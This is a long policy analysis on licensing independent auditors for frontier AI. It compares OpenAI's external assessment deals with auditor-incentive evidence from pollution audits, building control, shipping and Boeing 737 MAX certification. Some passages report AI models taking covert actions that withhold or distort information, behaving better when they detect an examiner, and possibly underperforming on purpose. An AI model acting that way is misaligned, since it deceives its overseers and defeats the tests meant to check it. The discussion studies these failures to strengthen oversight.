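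Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed were among the critics. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for the Hugging Face investigators. According to HeadTopics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, he said embedded auditing would work only if auditors really got employee-level access, rather than being hired for a specific job. Former employees may have grievances, but these three also knew what information existed inside the company.

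METR had asked for more. In October it wrote that independent researchers should ideally have roughly the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's first assessment would be narrower than the survey of misbehaviour METR had proposed.

OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for embedded assessments and that it expects to make the assessments deeper. Assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and Apollo can suggest candidates. The company also needs to protect its secrets, because the same assessor may later work for a competitor. Both points justify some restrictions, but neither explains why an assessor should have to tell management which employees approach it.

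A more important objection for licensing, raised by Thezvi, is that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. They are technical studies of models, tests and monitoring, which could contribute to an adequacy assessment but leave out most of what a compliance audit would cover. OpenAI says they support its commitments under the White House Accord, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes them as a first phase.

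### Where the tests themselves fall short

Better contracts would solve the problem of access, but some of the difficulties are scientific.

First, auditors run out of suitable tests as models improve. METR's measurements become unreliable above a time horizon of 16 hours because it has too few tasks that long. If time horizons double every four months, a test that needs 16-hour tasks today would need 128-hour tasks in a year.

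Testing a model on only a few long tasks gives a very uncertain result. If a model solves four out of five, its true success rate could be anywhere from 28% to 99% (a 95% confidence interval). If it solves 80 out of 100, the range narrows to between 71% and 87%. But somebody has to find out how long the tasks take people. Timing one person on each of 100 tasks that last 160 hours would require about eight years of full-time work. Many people could share the work, but the total would be the same, and testing the next generation of models might require even longer tasks.

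Rare failures are hard to measure for a similar reason. If a model behaves safely in 1,000 independent tests, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, or 3,000 failures in a million uses. An auditor would need about three million tests without a failure to show that the rate is below one in a million. Machines can run many tests cheaply, but only if a machine can also detect the failures.

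In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo measured how often models took "covert actions", which they defined as deliberately withholding or distorting information relevant to a task. After training meant to reduce these actions, the rate fell from 13% to 0.4% in OpenAI's o3 model and from 8.7% to 0.3% in o4-mini. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) warned that rare but serious failures remained, and that the results might be misleading if the models had become better at recognising tests. The lower rates could therefore mean that the models had become more honest, that they behaved better when they recognised a test, or both.

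#### Models that respond to the examiner

In August 2026 Transluce reported an experiment in which it gave frontier models the same tasks but varied who seemed to be asking. When the person appeared to work for an AI company, the models' answers tended to be more cautious and their reasoning longer and more critical. The effects were small on average, according to Krywko.

A small average effect may not distort an ordinary benchmark much. It would matter more in a test for rare misconduct, because a model that was careful only slightly more often in front of its examiner could hide most of the misconduct. Transluce's result shows that auditors can't assume a model behaves the same way with other users as it does in their tests, though it doesn't show that models hide dangerous behaviour from auditors.

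The problem is also becoming harder to detect. Older models' written reasoning sometimes showed that they had recognised the person asking. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, said that these signs are no longer visible in newer models, and that the field doesn't really know how to solve the problem.

Chiodo proposes sampling a model's behaviour when it doesn't detect that it is being observed. An assessor with access inside the company can do this by reading records of ordinary work instead of relying on staged tests. Apollo's agreement includes evidence from internal use, which gives Apollo an advantage over any outside tester. Steinhardt objects that random samples can't reveal new problems before they happen. An auditor probably needs both methods, since staged tests can explore dangerous situations that have not yet occurred, and records can show whether behaviour in the tests was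 typical.

Auditors also have to take some facts on trust. When METR evaluated GPT-5 in 2025, it used an AI system to review the model's reasoning and judged that the model was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose. It also asked OpenAI to complete an "assurance checklist", and the answers increased METR's confidence that the results were not misleading, according to its *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025). Such a checklist is sensible with a cooperative developer, but it can't protect an auditor from a developer that gives false answers, which is one reason Brundage and colleagues regard AAL-4 as out of reach for now.

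### How many assessors would the laws need?

There is no official count of people qualified to audit frontier AI, but the agreements with OpenAI allow a rough estimate of demand.

Apollo is sending six people for four months to examine one set of questions about alignment. If each of the four questions in the table at the start of this section needed a team of that size, a full assessment would occupy 24 people. Brundage and colleagues looked at the safety policies of seven companies (OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, xAI, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon). If five to seven developers met the FRONTIER Act's thresholds for a licensed auditor, assessing them all at once would take 120 to 168 people.

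The bill requires a report only every six months. If each assessment took four months and teams moved from one developer to the next, about 80 to 110 people could do the work. Continuous assessment, which GovAI recommends, would require the higher number. Chiodo argues that an audit team needs an expert for every role in the development team, which would require even larger teams. Compliance auditors for smaller developers would add to the total.

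The visible supply of auditors is much smaller. METR and Redwood sent three people to investigate the Hugging Face attack and two to review the monitoring system, and Apollo is sending six. These organisations have other staff, but they also have other work. The field could probably assess one or two developers thoroughly today, but not all of them every six months.

Conflicts of interest reduce the supply further, because in such a small field the people who understand a company's safeguards best have often worked on them. California's AB 1405 will forbid registered auditors to evaluate their own earlier work. Goodfire will help OpenAI debug its training, so it would be a poor choice to judge later whether that training was safe. Apollo helped develop and test OpenAI's method for reducing covert actions.

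The shortage should ease if the laws create steady demand, and the FRONTIER Act's deadlines would allow about two years to train people. Auditors can also use AI to do more with the same staff, as METR's investigators did. But then the audit's quality depends on AI tools that auditors can't yet fully check.

### Would government examiners do any better?

Supporters of licensing can reply that most of these problems would affect any examiner. A model that recognises tests would do so whether the tester worked for a private auditor or a government agency. The agency would also run out of long tasks to test models on.

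This reply is good on the science but less convincing on access. Brundage and colleagues found that the few early experiments with deeper access, such as to models' reasoning and internal documents, mostly involved government institutes. They nevertheless favour private auditors under public oversight, for much the same reasons as Hadfield and Clark. These findings don't settle whether government institutes or private auditors would do better under a law that gave both the same access.

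These limits create one problem specific to licensing. A public institute can publish the faults it found without judging whether the model is safe overall. Under the FRONTIER Act, officials would have to approve an auditor's methods in advance, and the auditor would then have to judge whether catastrophic risk is acceptably low. Current methods don't support either judgement with much confidence.

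Congress could reduce this problem by requiring every report to state its assurance level and list what the auditor could not examine. An auditor working at AAL-1 could honestly state that it found no serious fault in the systems and records it saw, but not that the company had shown it everything that mattered.

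## Do auditors chosen and paid by their clients stay honest?

An auditor who reports a serious fault may lose the client. Gabriel Weil's comparison with the credit-rating agencies suggests that this pressure corrupts auditors, but it can't show how often that happens or what would prevent it. Better evidence comes from older industries, where researchers and officials have checked private auditors' findings against independent ones.

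### The experiment in Gujarat

The strongest evidence comes from Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. In 1996 its High Court ordered highly polluting plants to submit a yearly audit by an outside firm that they chose and paid. Auditors visited each plant for about a day in each of three seasons, measured the pollution in its wastewater and chimney gases, and reported to the plant and the state regulator.

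The written rules were strict. Each audit team had to have four qualified members and renew its certification every two years. It could audit at most 15 plants a year, and its firm could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. The regulator could disqualify auditors who filed inaccurate reports.

Even so, the regulator, the auditors and the plants all said that the audits were unreliable. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) on average for an audit, but a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements they reported.

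Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different arrangement over two years. Their sample was 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat, mostly textile factories. A random draw put 233 of them under new rules and left the other 240 under the old ones. The new rules made four changes:

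1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, enough to cover real measurements and a small profit.
3. Engineering colleges made unannounced back-checks, repeating a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

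Near the end of the second year, the colleges also back-checked some plants that were still under the old rules. Duflo and colleagues could then compare auditors' reports with independent measurements in both groups.

#### How much the auditors misreported

Under the old rules, auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates, an air pollutant. The back-checks found that 59% did. Auditors reported readings between 75% and 100% of the limit for 73% of plants, but only 19% of the back-check readings fell in that range. A dishonest auditor may prefer readings just below the limit because they attract less attention than very low ones.

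Across all the pollutants, the back-checks found 56% of readings within the limits, while the auditors reported 85%. So the auditors falsely reported about 29 of every 100 readings as compliant. The new rules reduced this by about 80%, to roughly 5 in 100.

In the second year, 15 audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once, and the same firm reported more pollution at plants under the new rules than at plants under the old ones. The improvement therefore did not come from replacing bad auditors with good ones. This suggests that a licensing authority can't solve the problem just by checking applicants' qualifications and character.

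Plants under the new rules also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than the comparison group's. (A standard deviation measures how widely readings vary.) Part of this difference came from a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group. When Duflo and colleagues limited the influence of the most extreme readings, the difference shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

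The reductions came mainly from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. This is probably because the regulator rarely punished small violations severely. When its own inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, it threatened closure or cut off the plant's utilities over 70% of the time. For readings less than one and a half times the limit, it did so less than 10% of the time. Honest audits seem to have changed behaviour where plants expected serious penalties.

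Duflo and colleagues tentatively put the cost of the reform at $1,300 per plant and its benefits at $7,300. Two years may be too short to show whether auditors would eventually find ways around the new rules, for example by colluding with the people who checked them.

#### Which change did the work?

The experiment can't separate the effects of the four changes, because every plant under the new rules got all of them. Testing every combination would have meant splitting the plants into 16 groups of about 30, and groups that small wouldn't have given clear results.

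The changes probably also depend on each other. If plants still choose their auditors, a lenient auditor can attract clients even when someone checks a few of its readings. An auditor who gets a higher fee but faces no checks can keep the extra money and still invent figures. Random assignment won't help much if the fee is too low to pay for the measurements.

There is some evidence on individual parts of the package. Reported pollution at plants under the new rules rose by about 0.26 standard deviations when the accuracy bonus began, with no similar rise in the comparison group. Auditors who had recently been through a back-check also reported more accurately at plants under the old rules. But Duflo and colleagues did not randomise either comparison, so other factors could explain the differences. A legislature that adopted only one of the four changes could not cite Gujarat as proof that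 the change would work alone.

### Competition between New York's testing stations

New York State requires emissions tests for cars and lets private garages do them. A driver whose car fails has to pay for repairs, so many drivers prefer a garage that will pass their car even if it should fail.

Bennett et al. (2013), in *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, investigated whether competition makes garages more lenient, using data on 28 million tests at more than 11,000 facilities. They could not watch inspectors cheat, so they inferred leniency from pass rates. A garage might pass more cars simply because its customers drive newer ones, so they adjusted for differences between vehicles. They then checked whether garages with more rivals nearby passed more cars than expected.

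Car inspection garages with more competitors were more likely to pass cars that should have failed, and so were new garages. Garages with more competitors were also more likely to lose the customers they failed, which gives them a reason to be lenient. Bennett et al. estimated that this leniency could have let about 39,000 cars in one state pass when they should have failed.

This evidence is weaker than the evidence from Gujarat, because nobody assigned competitors to garages at random or retested the cars. Areas with many garages may differ from other areas in ways the data don't capture. But the customers' behaviour fits the explanation well, and the study shows the problem is not confined to countries with weak enforcement.

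A fixed fee could backfire if clients still choose their auditors. According to the abstract of *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, competition is especially likely to encourage illegal services when firms can't compete freely on price. New York limits what garages may charge, so a garage that wants more customers has to offer something else, and leniency costs it very little. Hadfield and Clark's private regulators would face a similar temptation unless the government could tell which of them were lenient.

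### Building inspectors in England and New Zealand

In June 2017 a fire at Grenfell Tower, a block of flats in London, killed 72 people. It spread over the outside of the building through cladding panels with a flammable plastic core. The public inquiry's final report, published in September 2024, criticised both the bodies that certified building products and the system for inspecting building work.

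The British Board of Agrément, a private non-profit body, had certified the panels. According to CIBSE Journal's *A disaster waiting to happen*, the inquiry found that the manufacturer, Arconic, had concealed how dangerous the panels were and caused the Board to make statements Arconic knew were false. It also found that the Board and Local Authority Building Control, which represents councils' inspectors, had failed to ensure that product certificates were accurate and based on test evidence. Like the certifier of PIP's breast implants, the Board relied too much on what a dishonest client told it.

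Since the 1980s, developers in England have been able to choose a private inspector instead of the local council to check their plans and construction work. The public inquiry into the 2017 Grenfell Tower fire found that private inspectors had a commercial incentive to win and keep clients, which conflicted with their duty to the public. Councils had a similar conflict because they competed for the same work.

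The inquiry particularly criticized the National House Building Council, the largest private inspector. Scottish Construction Now's *Grenfell* reports that the council was "unwilling to upset its customers" by revealing how widely builders used combustible insulation on tall buildings.

However, the local council, not a private inspector, approved the work on Grenfell Tower, and it also shared responsibility for the building's fire safety. Paying inspectors from public funds would not have removed that conflict of interest. A government that examined AI models while buying them or promoting its national AI companies could have a similar conflict.

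#### A panel recommends ending the choice

The government set up a panel under the engineer Judith Hackitt to consider whether people with a commercial interest should carry out building control. The Building Control Independent Panel (2026) concluded that nobody designing a system from scratch would let developers choose their own regulator. It described several ways in which this choice weakens inspections:

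- Competition can push fees below the cost of a proper inspection. The panel heard of standard houses that inspectors visited only at completion, when they could no longer see some structural defects.
- Private inspectors can't issue formal enforcement notices. They have to hand the project back to the council and lose the client, so some may put this off.
- Councils that need income from developers feel the same pressure to keep them happy.

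The Building Control Independent Panel proposes keeping private inspectors but having new public bodies allocate their work according to competence, capacity and risk. This resembles the Gujarat reform, except that the allocation would not be random. Until the change was complete, developers could state a preference, but the public body would make the final decision.

The panel based its findings on interviews, visits and written evidence, so it can't say how many inspections were too lenient. It also reported that England was already about 2,000 inspectors short and would probably lose another 1,500 to retirement by 2035. Having a public body assign inspectors would not fix that shortage, and with too few competent inspectors, the body might have little choice about whom to send.

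A 2022 law ended developers' choice only for high-rise residential and other higher-risk buildings. In May 2026 the UK government's *Building Control Independent Panel report* (2026) accepted the panel's overall diagnosis and promised more analysis and, where required, consultation, but did not commit to ending the choice for other buildings.

The government also rejected the inquiry's proposal that a new construction regulator test and certify products itself. According to Osborne Clarke's *The Built Environment*, the government's reason was that the regulator would have a conflict of interest if it both set the rules and policed its own compliance. The same objection could apply to public examiners of AI, although separate agencies could set the standards and do the testing.

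Scotland never let private firms compete for building control, so the Scottish Government's *Grenfell Tower Inquiry recommendations* (2026) treats the commercial conflict of interest as an English problem. Yet the UK government's *Problem statement for the Building Control Independent Panel* notes that combustible cladding was found across the United Kingdom. A purely public system can avoid auditor shopping and still miss a dangerous product if its inspectors rely on misleading certificates.

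#### New Zealand's leaky homes

New Zealand also opened building control to private competition. Its Building Act 1991 replaced many detailed requirements with a code that specified how a building should perform, such as by keeping water out. Owners could choose either the council or an approved private certifier to check their plans and building work.

Over the following decade, builders built many houses with flat plaster-like cladding and little or no roof overhang. Water got behind the cladding and could not dry out, and the framing often rotted because builders had started to use untreated timber. In 2009 the accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers estimated that about 42,000 homes were affected and that repairs and related costs would total NZ$11.3 billion. The number of homes was very uncertain, with estimates ranging from 22,000 to 89,000.

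Parliament effectively ended the private certifiers' role in 2004, but councils had approved many leaky homes too. Inspectors of both kinds were applying a loosely worded code to new materials that they did not understand well. The case shows that outcome-based rules with private certifiers can fail badly, but not how much of the failure came from the certifiers' incentives.

A lenient certifier could also look as good as a careful one for years, because walls could rot that long before anyone noticed. By then, the certifier had approved many more houses with the same design.

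### How ports check the ship inspectors

Shipowners choose and pay the classification societies that inspect their ships, yet this arrangement has worked fairly well. These private bodies write technical rules for ships and survey the ships during construction and throughout their working lives. Many governments also authorise them to carry out inspections that international treaties require. The dozen or so members of the International Association of Classification Societies cover more than 90% of the world's cargo tonnage.

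Ship classification began in 1760, when underwriters who met at Lloyd's coffee house in London set up a register of ships' condition so they would know what they were insuring. Shipowners disliked how it graded their ships and started a rival register in 1799. Competition nearly ruined both, and they merged in 1834. Weil's insurance proposal would restore something like the original arrangement, in which the people who bore the losses paid for the inspections.

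Today an owner who finds one society too strict can move the ship to another. To discourage this, the association requires the new society to get the ship's survey record from the old one, and the owner can't escape overdue surveys and repairs by switching. The same precaution would be useful in any market where clients can change auditors.

Port inspections give the societies a stronger reason to be careful. In 1982 a group of European governments signed the Paris Memorandum of Understanding, under which they inspect foreign ships that call at their ports. The group now carries out roughly 17,000 inspections a year and detains about 4% of the ships it inspects. A detained ship can't leave until the owner fixes the dangerous defects.

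Inspectors also record whether the classification society should have caught the problem. For example, a society would probably be responsible for severe corrosion that must have existed when it last surveyed the hull, but not for a lifeboat that the crew damaged last week. The Paris group publishes each society's record over three years and grades its performance from high to very low. The large societies are usually responsible for detentions in well under 1% of inspections.

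The grades affect how often ships are inspected. A ship can qualify as low risk only if its society has a high grade. Low-risk ships usually go two to three years between routine port inspections, while high-risk ships face one about every six months. Inspections take time and can lead to costly delays, so owners have a reason to choose a strict society. Drivers in New York have a reason to choose a lenient garage, since a strict one offers them no comparable advantage.

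These figures have limits because a port inspection is much shorter than a full survey and may miss defects deep inside the hull. In December 1999 the tanker Erika broke in two off the French coast, spilling about 20,000 tonnes of oil, even though it had valid certificates. A society may also get a good grade simply because its clients are more careful.

Shipping has become much safer over the same period. The insurer Allianz counted 26 large ships lost in 2023, compared with more than 200 a year in the early 1990s. Much of this improvement probably came from better navigation, newer ships and stricter treaties rather than from classification. But the record does show that safety can be high and rising when clients pay their inspectors and somebody else regularly checks the results.

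### Why testing laboratories may have less reason to cheat

The laboratories that certify water coolers and other workplace equipment for OSHA also depend on fees from manufacturers. OSHA does not publish a performance table like the one for classification societies, and no experiment has compared its laboratories with laboratories that manufacturers don't choose. The system has run since 1988 without a scandal on the scale of PIP or Grenfell, which is encouraging but fairly weak evidence, since some errors may have gone unnoticed.

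Several features of the work make cheating less attractive. Electrical safety tests are mostly standardised, so a second laboratory can buy the same cooler and repeat them. OSHA's audits and the laboratories' own factory inspections are further checks. A large laboratory also puts the same mark on the products of thousands of clients, so being caught protecting one manufacturer could damage the mark that all the others pay for.

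Electrical failures are also easy to see. In the winter of 2015–16, the US consumer-safety agency received 52 reports of fires involving self-balancing scooters, known as hoverboards, in about 11 weeks. By February 2016, Underwriters Laboratories, one of the laboratories OSHA recognises, had a safety test for the scooters' electrical systems, and the consumer-safety agency told manufacturers to meet it. The fires revealed the danger before many millions of people had bought a hoverboard, whereas the rot in New Zealand's walls stayed hidden for years.

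Even standardised testing needs outside checks. In January 2026, four Chinese laboratories that tested consumer products lost their US accreditation. Independent tests helped expose some of their unreliable certificates.

### What separates the failures from the successes

The table compares the main cases on three features that seem to matter.

| Case | Who chooses the auditor | Who rechecks the work | How quickly failures show |
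|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat, old rules | The plant | Hardly anyone | Slowly, because nobody can easily trace pollution to one false report |
| Gujarat, new rules | The researchers, at random | Engineering colleges, for 20% of readings | Within weeks, through back-checks |
| New Zealand homes | The owner | Too few people to catch the problem early | Often after years |
| English building control | The developer, except for higher-risk buildings | A national regulator, which lacks reliable data | Often after years, or in a fire |
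| Classification societies | The shipowner | Port inspectors, who publish the results | Often at the next port inspection |
| OSHA's laboratories | The manufacturer | OSHA, through audits of laboratories | Often quickly, through shocks and fires |

Letting clients choose their auditors has worked in some cases and failed in others, so it does not always corrupt auditors. The cases that work all have some independent check, and failures in them tend to become visible fairly soon. Client choice looks much more dangerous where those conditions are missing.

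Six cases can't prove this, and they differ in many other ways. The Gujarat experiment supports part of the pattern, but its design does not show whether rechecking alone would have worked. Shipping suggests that rechecking alone can be enough, at least when inspectors publish each auditor's record and clients benefit from choosing a good one.

Reputation without such checks seems less reliable. Duflo and colleagues point out that auditors in concentrated markets may have more reason to protect their reputations, but that in recent American history this has not been enough without oversight. Reputation keeps auditors honest only if people can tell which ones are accurate, and a client may prefer an auditor known to be lenient.

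### What the AI laws would change

The FRONTIER Act, as introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives, and California's new laws restrict conflicts of interest but let developers hire their own auditors. The federal bill also bans compliance audit fees that depend on the result.

A ban on result-based fees prevents the crudest corruption, such as a bonus for a clean report, but a developer can still hire a different auditor the next year. In Gujarat, the need for future business could make auditors dishonest even without such a bonus, and strict qualifications and limits on repeat audits did not prevent this.

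The pressure could be stronger in AI because there are so few clients. An auditor with two developers as clients, each paying the same fee, would lose half its income if one left. A developer can also offer favours outside the audit contract, such as research funding, free computing or jobs for the auditor's staff. Assigning auditors at random would make it harder for developers to shop for a lenient one, but it would not remove these other incentives.

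California's November 2026 recommendations come closest to the Gujarat reform because they suggest that officials consider assigning auditors to developers. A common fund, financed by a levy on developers, could then pay the auditors. The fee would have to cover a thorough assessment, so the state would need to know roughly how many people and how much computing one requires.

True random assignment may be impractical at first. Some auditors will have to step aside because they have worked on a developer's safeguards, which may leave only one suitable auditor. A new auditor also needs time to learn how a developer's systems work. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year where starting a new relationship is expensive. An official could instead choose among qualified auditors and publish the reasons, which would preserve much of the independence of random assignment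 while taking account of differences between auditors.

#### Back-checking an AI audit

The FRONTIER Act would let the government order another assessment to see whether an IVO's findings can be reproduced, but does not require this for any fixed share of assessments. Gujarat's 20% back-check rate would also deter less in such a small market. At that rate, an auditor who falsified reports on 15 plants would have a 96% chance of at least one back-check, while an AI auditor who falsified reports on its only two clients would have a 36% chance. A regulator could instead check part of every assessment.

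Some of this would be easier with AI than in Gujarat, where pollution could change between the audit and the back-check. A developer can keep an exact copy of the model that the auditor tested, so a second team could repeat the same hacking tests and compare the success rates. If the first auditor reported 10% and the second team found 60%, chance would be an unlikely explanation unless there were few tasks.

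An adequacy assessment is harder to check, because two honest auditors with the same test results could still reach different judgements. Auditors who earn bonuses for agreeing with the back-checker might learn to guess the back-checker's opinion. It would be safer to link pay to repeatable measurements and have auditors publish the reasons for their broader judgements.

Duflo and colleagues mention another approach from economic theory, in which the person in charge secretly changes something and sees whether the inspector reports it. An AI regulator could ask a developer's security staff to plant a harmless fault in a copy of the monitoring system. If the auditor missed it, the regulator would learn something about the auditor's skill or honesty without waiting for an accident. The developer would have to keep the fault secret from the auditor, so the regulator could not rely on this test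 if it suspected the two of colluding.

Officials also have to act on honest reports. The Gujarat plants that reduced pollution most were those that risked losing their electricity. Better incentives for AI auditors would give officials more accurate information, but developers would have much less reason to act on it if they expected officials to ignore it.

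## Can a regulator supervise the work it delegates? Aviation

Officials can act on an auditor's report only if they understand it and can tell what it leaves out. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has decades of practice at this, because it delegates most of the work of certifying new aircraft. Flying became very safe during that time. Then two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing all 346 people on board. The FAA had certified the aircraft without fully understanding the software that helped cause both crashes.

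The FAA's delegates work for the manufacturer, so they are less independent than the auditors in the FRONTIER Act would be. An engineer at Boeing can design aircraft on one project and make findings for the government on another, and Boeing pays for both. The 737 MAX is therefore a poor guide to how honest outside auditors would be, though it does show how a regulator can lose track of work it has delegated.

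### Employees who certify their employer's aircraft

A new aircraft design needs a type certificate from the FAA, and somebody has to find that each part of the design complies with the safety rules. The law lets the FAA delegate these findings to qualified people outside the agency. For many years it appointed individual engineers. Many of them worked for manufacturers, but an FAA contact supervised each of them.

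In 2005 the FAA created Organization Designation Authorization (ODA), which it had fully introduced by 2009. Under ODA, the FAA authorises a company, and the company manages the employees who make findings on the FAA's behalf. Boeing chose its own delegates, who numbered about 1,500. Its managers passed information between them and the FAA's engineers, which saved the agency from answering many separate questions.

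The FAA meant to delegate low-risk, well-understood designs and to examine new or safety-critical ones itself, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). Aircraft were becoming more complex, and the agency had too few engineers to check everything. Manufacturers also wanted faster and more predictable approvals. In 2012 Congress told the FAA to work with the industry on improving certification. An FAA manager and a Boeing official led the resulting committee, and the FAA expanded Organization Designation Authorization (ODA) on the committee's advice.

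Congress went further in a law of 5 October 2018, 24 days before the first 737 MAX crash. Once the FAA had approved a company's procedures manual, the law required it to fully delegate every function in the manual, unless an inspection or investigation gave it a safety reason not to.

In 2018 four American manufacturers, acting as FAA delegates, approved about 94% of the certification activities for their own aircraft. That figure counts activities, so a routine check of a seat could count the same as a difficult judgement about the flight controls. Daniel Elwell, then acting head of the FAA, told the Senate in 2019 that ending delegation would require about 10,000 more employees and another $1.8 billion.

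### How the 737 MAX got its certificate

The 737 MAX, the latest version of an aircraft the FAA first certified in 1967, had larger engines that changed how it handled. To meet the FAA's handling rules, Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that pushes the nose down by moving the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail. The first version of MCAS was for unusual high-speed turns.

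Boeing wanted pilots of the previous 737 to be able to fly the MAX without simulator training. In June 2013 a group of its employees worried that emphasising that MCAS was new could lead to a "greater certification and training impact". They decided to describe it outside the company as an addition to Speed Trim, an existing system, and one of the FAA's delegates at Boeing approved the plan. The House committee accepts that the description was technically accurate, and that Boeing also gave the FAA some documents that called MCAS new.

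The FAA was meanwhile handing over more of the work. In 2013 it delegated 28 of 87 certification tasks to Boeing, or 32%. By November 2016 it had delegated 79 of 91, or 87%. The FAA first kept the safety documents related to MCAS and later delegated them too, as the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) found. (The review team came from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities.)

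The most important change came in March 2016, when Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds because flight tests had shown that the MAX handled unacceptably when flying slowly and close to a stall. The software could now move the stabilizer by up to 2.5 degrees at a time instead of 0.6, and do so repeatedly. It relied on one sensor that measured the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If that sensor failed, MCAS could keep forcing the nose down in ordinary flight.

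Only one of the three FAA offices that most needed to know about the change heard of it in time:

| FAA office | Its job | When its staff learned of the change |
|---|---|---|
| Seattle certification office | Flight tests | In 2016, because the change affected tests they took part in |
| Boeing oversight office | Supervising Boeing's delegates | After the first crash |
| Aircraft Evaluation Group | Deciding what training pilots needed | After the first crash |

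The Seattle office did not tell the other two. Boeing did not update its certification plans or notify the oversight office. In the month of the redesign, Boeing asked the Aircraft Evaluation Group to let it remove MCAS from the pilots' manual, and the group agreed without knowing how powerful the software had become.

FAA engineers could still have questioned Boeing's safety analysis, but they received only a summary, which left out some important assumptions and arrived too late to influence the design. One assumption was that pilots would respond to a malfunction within four seconds. MCAS moved the stabilizer 0.27 degrees a second, or about 1.1 degrees in four seconds, which Boeing thought a pilot could easily correct. But one of Boeing's test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator, and described the result as "catastrophic". In ten seconds MCAS could move the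 stabilizer the full 2.5 degrees.

Several delegates knew about the simulator test and did not tell the FAA, because no rule specifically required them to. In June 2016 another delegate asked what would happen if MCAS activated repeatedly. Boeing concluded that repeated activation broke no requirement and made minor adjustments, and the FAA never heard about the concern.

The FAA certified the aircraft on 8 March 2017. In both crashes a faulty sensor reading triggered MCAS, more than 20 times on the Lion Air flight in Indonesia and four times on the Ethiopian Airlines flight.

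### Disclosure, delegation and expertise

Democratic staff wrote the House committee's account, and Republicans on the committee called it "partisan", according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. But the international review and the Transportation Department's inspector general reached similar conclusions about the FAA's oversight. The case also shows that an aircraft can pass a compliance audit without being safe. In a 2021 audit, the inspector general found that the FAA and Boeing had followed the established certification process, but that the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash, according to AVweb's *OIG 737 MAX Audit Finds FAA Process Issues*.

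Delegation was only one of the causes, and ending it would not have been enough. If the FAA had reviewed every MCAS document itself but Boeing had still failed to update them, government engineers would have reviewed an older, weaker version of the system. In a January 2021 agreement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the Aircraft Evaluation Group about MCAS. A jury acquitted one of the two in 2022. An outside auditor can miss an undisclosed change as easily as a government engineer can.

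The FAA made a serious mistake in delegating the safety documents for MCAS, a novel system. The Joint Authorities Technical Review team believes that if the agency's technical staff had fully understood MCAS, they would probably have demanded a separate analysis. That analysis would probably have shown that the stabilizer could overpower the elevator, the part of the tail that pilots use to raise the nose.

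Working for Boeing probably made the delegates less willing to report problems. In a Boeing survey from November 2016, 39% of the delegates who responded perceived potential "undue pressure", and 29% worried about what would happen if they reported it. Boeing managers would not decide an outside auditor's promotions. However, the delegates knew about the simulator test because they worked at Boeing, and an outsider might never have learned of it. Replacing employees with independent auditors removes one reason for silence, but the auditors then need another way to learn what employees know.

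Some failures would have happened without delegation. The four-second assumption followed the FAA's own guidance for test flights, where pilots know that a malfunction is coming. The Joint Authorities Technical Review team found no studies that supported the guidance, part of which dated to at least 1968. A NASA study had found that airline pilots took much longer to respond, even to events they expected. The FAA also had very few specialists in human factors, the study of how people interact with machines.

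Slow rulemaking contributed too. An advisory committee had recommended new rules for safety assessments in 2002, but the FAA did not finish them until 2024, so Boeing could use outdated guidance for the MAX. Delegates can apply rules quickly, but their findings will be out of date if the rules are. The agency's process for approving updated versions of old aircraft also concentrated on the parts that had changed and did not adequately consider how the changes worked together.

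In December 2018, after the first crash, the FAA estimated that the MAX could have about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet if nobody fixed the software. The agency had not delegated the decision about whether to ground the aircraft. It let the MAX keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix, and a second one crashed three months later.

### Does delegation erode a regulator's expertise?

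Critics of delegation argue that an agency's engineers learn by examining designs, so they lose their skills when company employees do it instead. The engineers then get worse at deciding which findings are safe to delegate, and the agency depends on the company even more.

The FAA's Boeing oversight office fits this description fairly well. At the time of the 2019 review, it had 45 employees. Of these, 24 were engineers, or about one for every 60 Boeing delegates, and only six were senior engineers. The office had two technical staff for each of Boeing's aircraft programmes, and some of them were new to the work. The Joint Authorities Technical Review team thought some FAA engineers may have lacked the insight to assess compliance because they had not been involved enough.

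In 2015 the inspector general found that the FAA's oversight of delegates often turned up paperwork errors instead of problems that could endanger an aircraft. In February 2017, a month before the MAX got its certificate, three unions objected to a plan that they said would cut engineers' involvement in certification oversight by 60%. They argued that audits after the fact were unlikely to catch an unsafe design.

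Staff morale was also poor. In a survey of the FAA's safety organisation that ended in February 2020, one employee compared dealing with Boeing to "showing up to a knife fight with Nerf weapons". Among respondents in the aircraft certification service, 56% thought that outside pressure interfered with safety decisions. However, only a quarter of the organisation's staff responded, and unhappy employees may have been more likely to respond.

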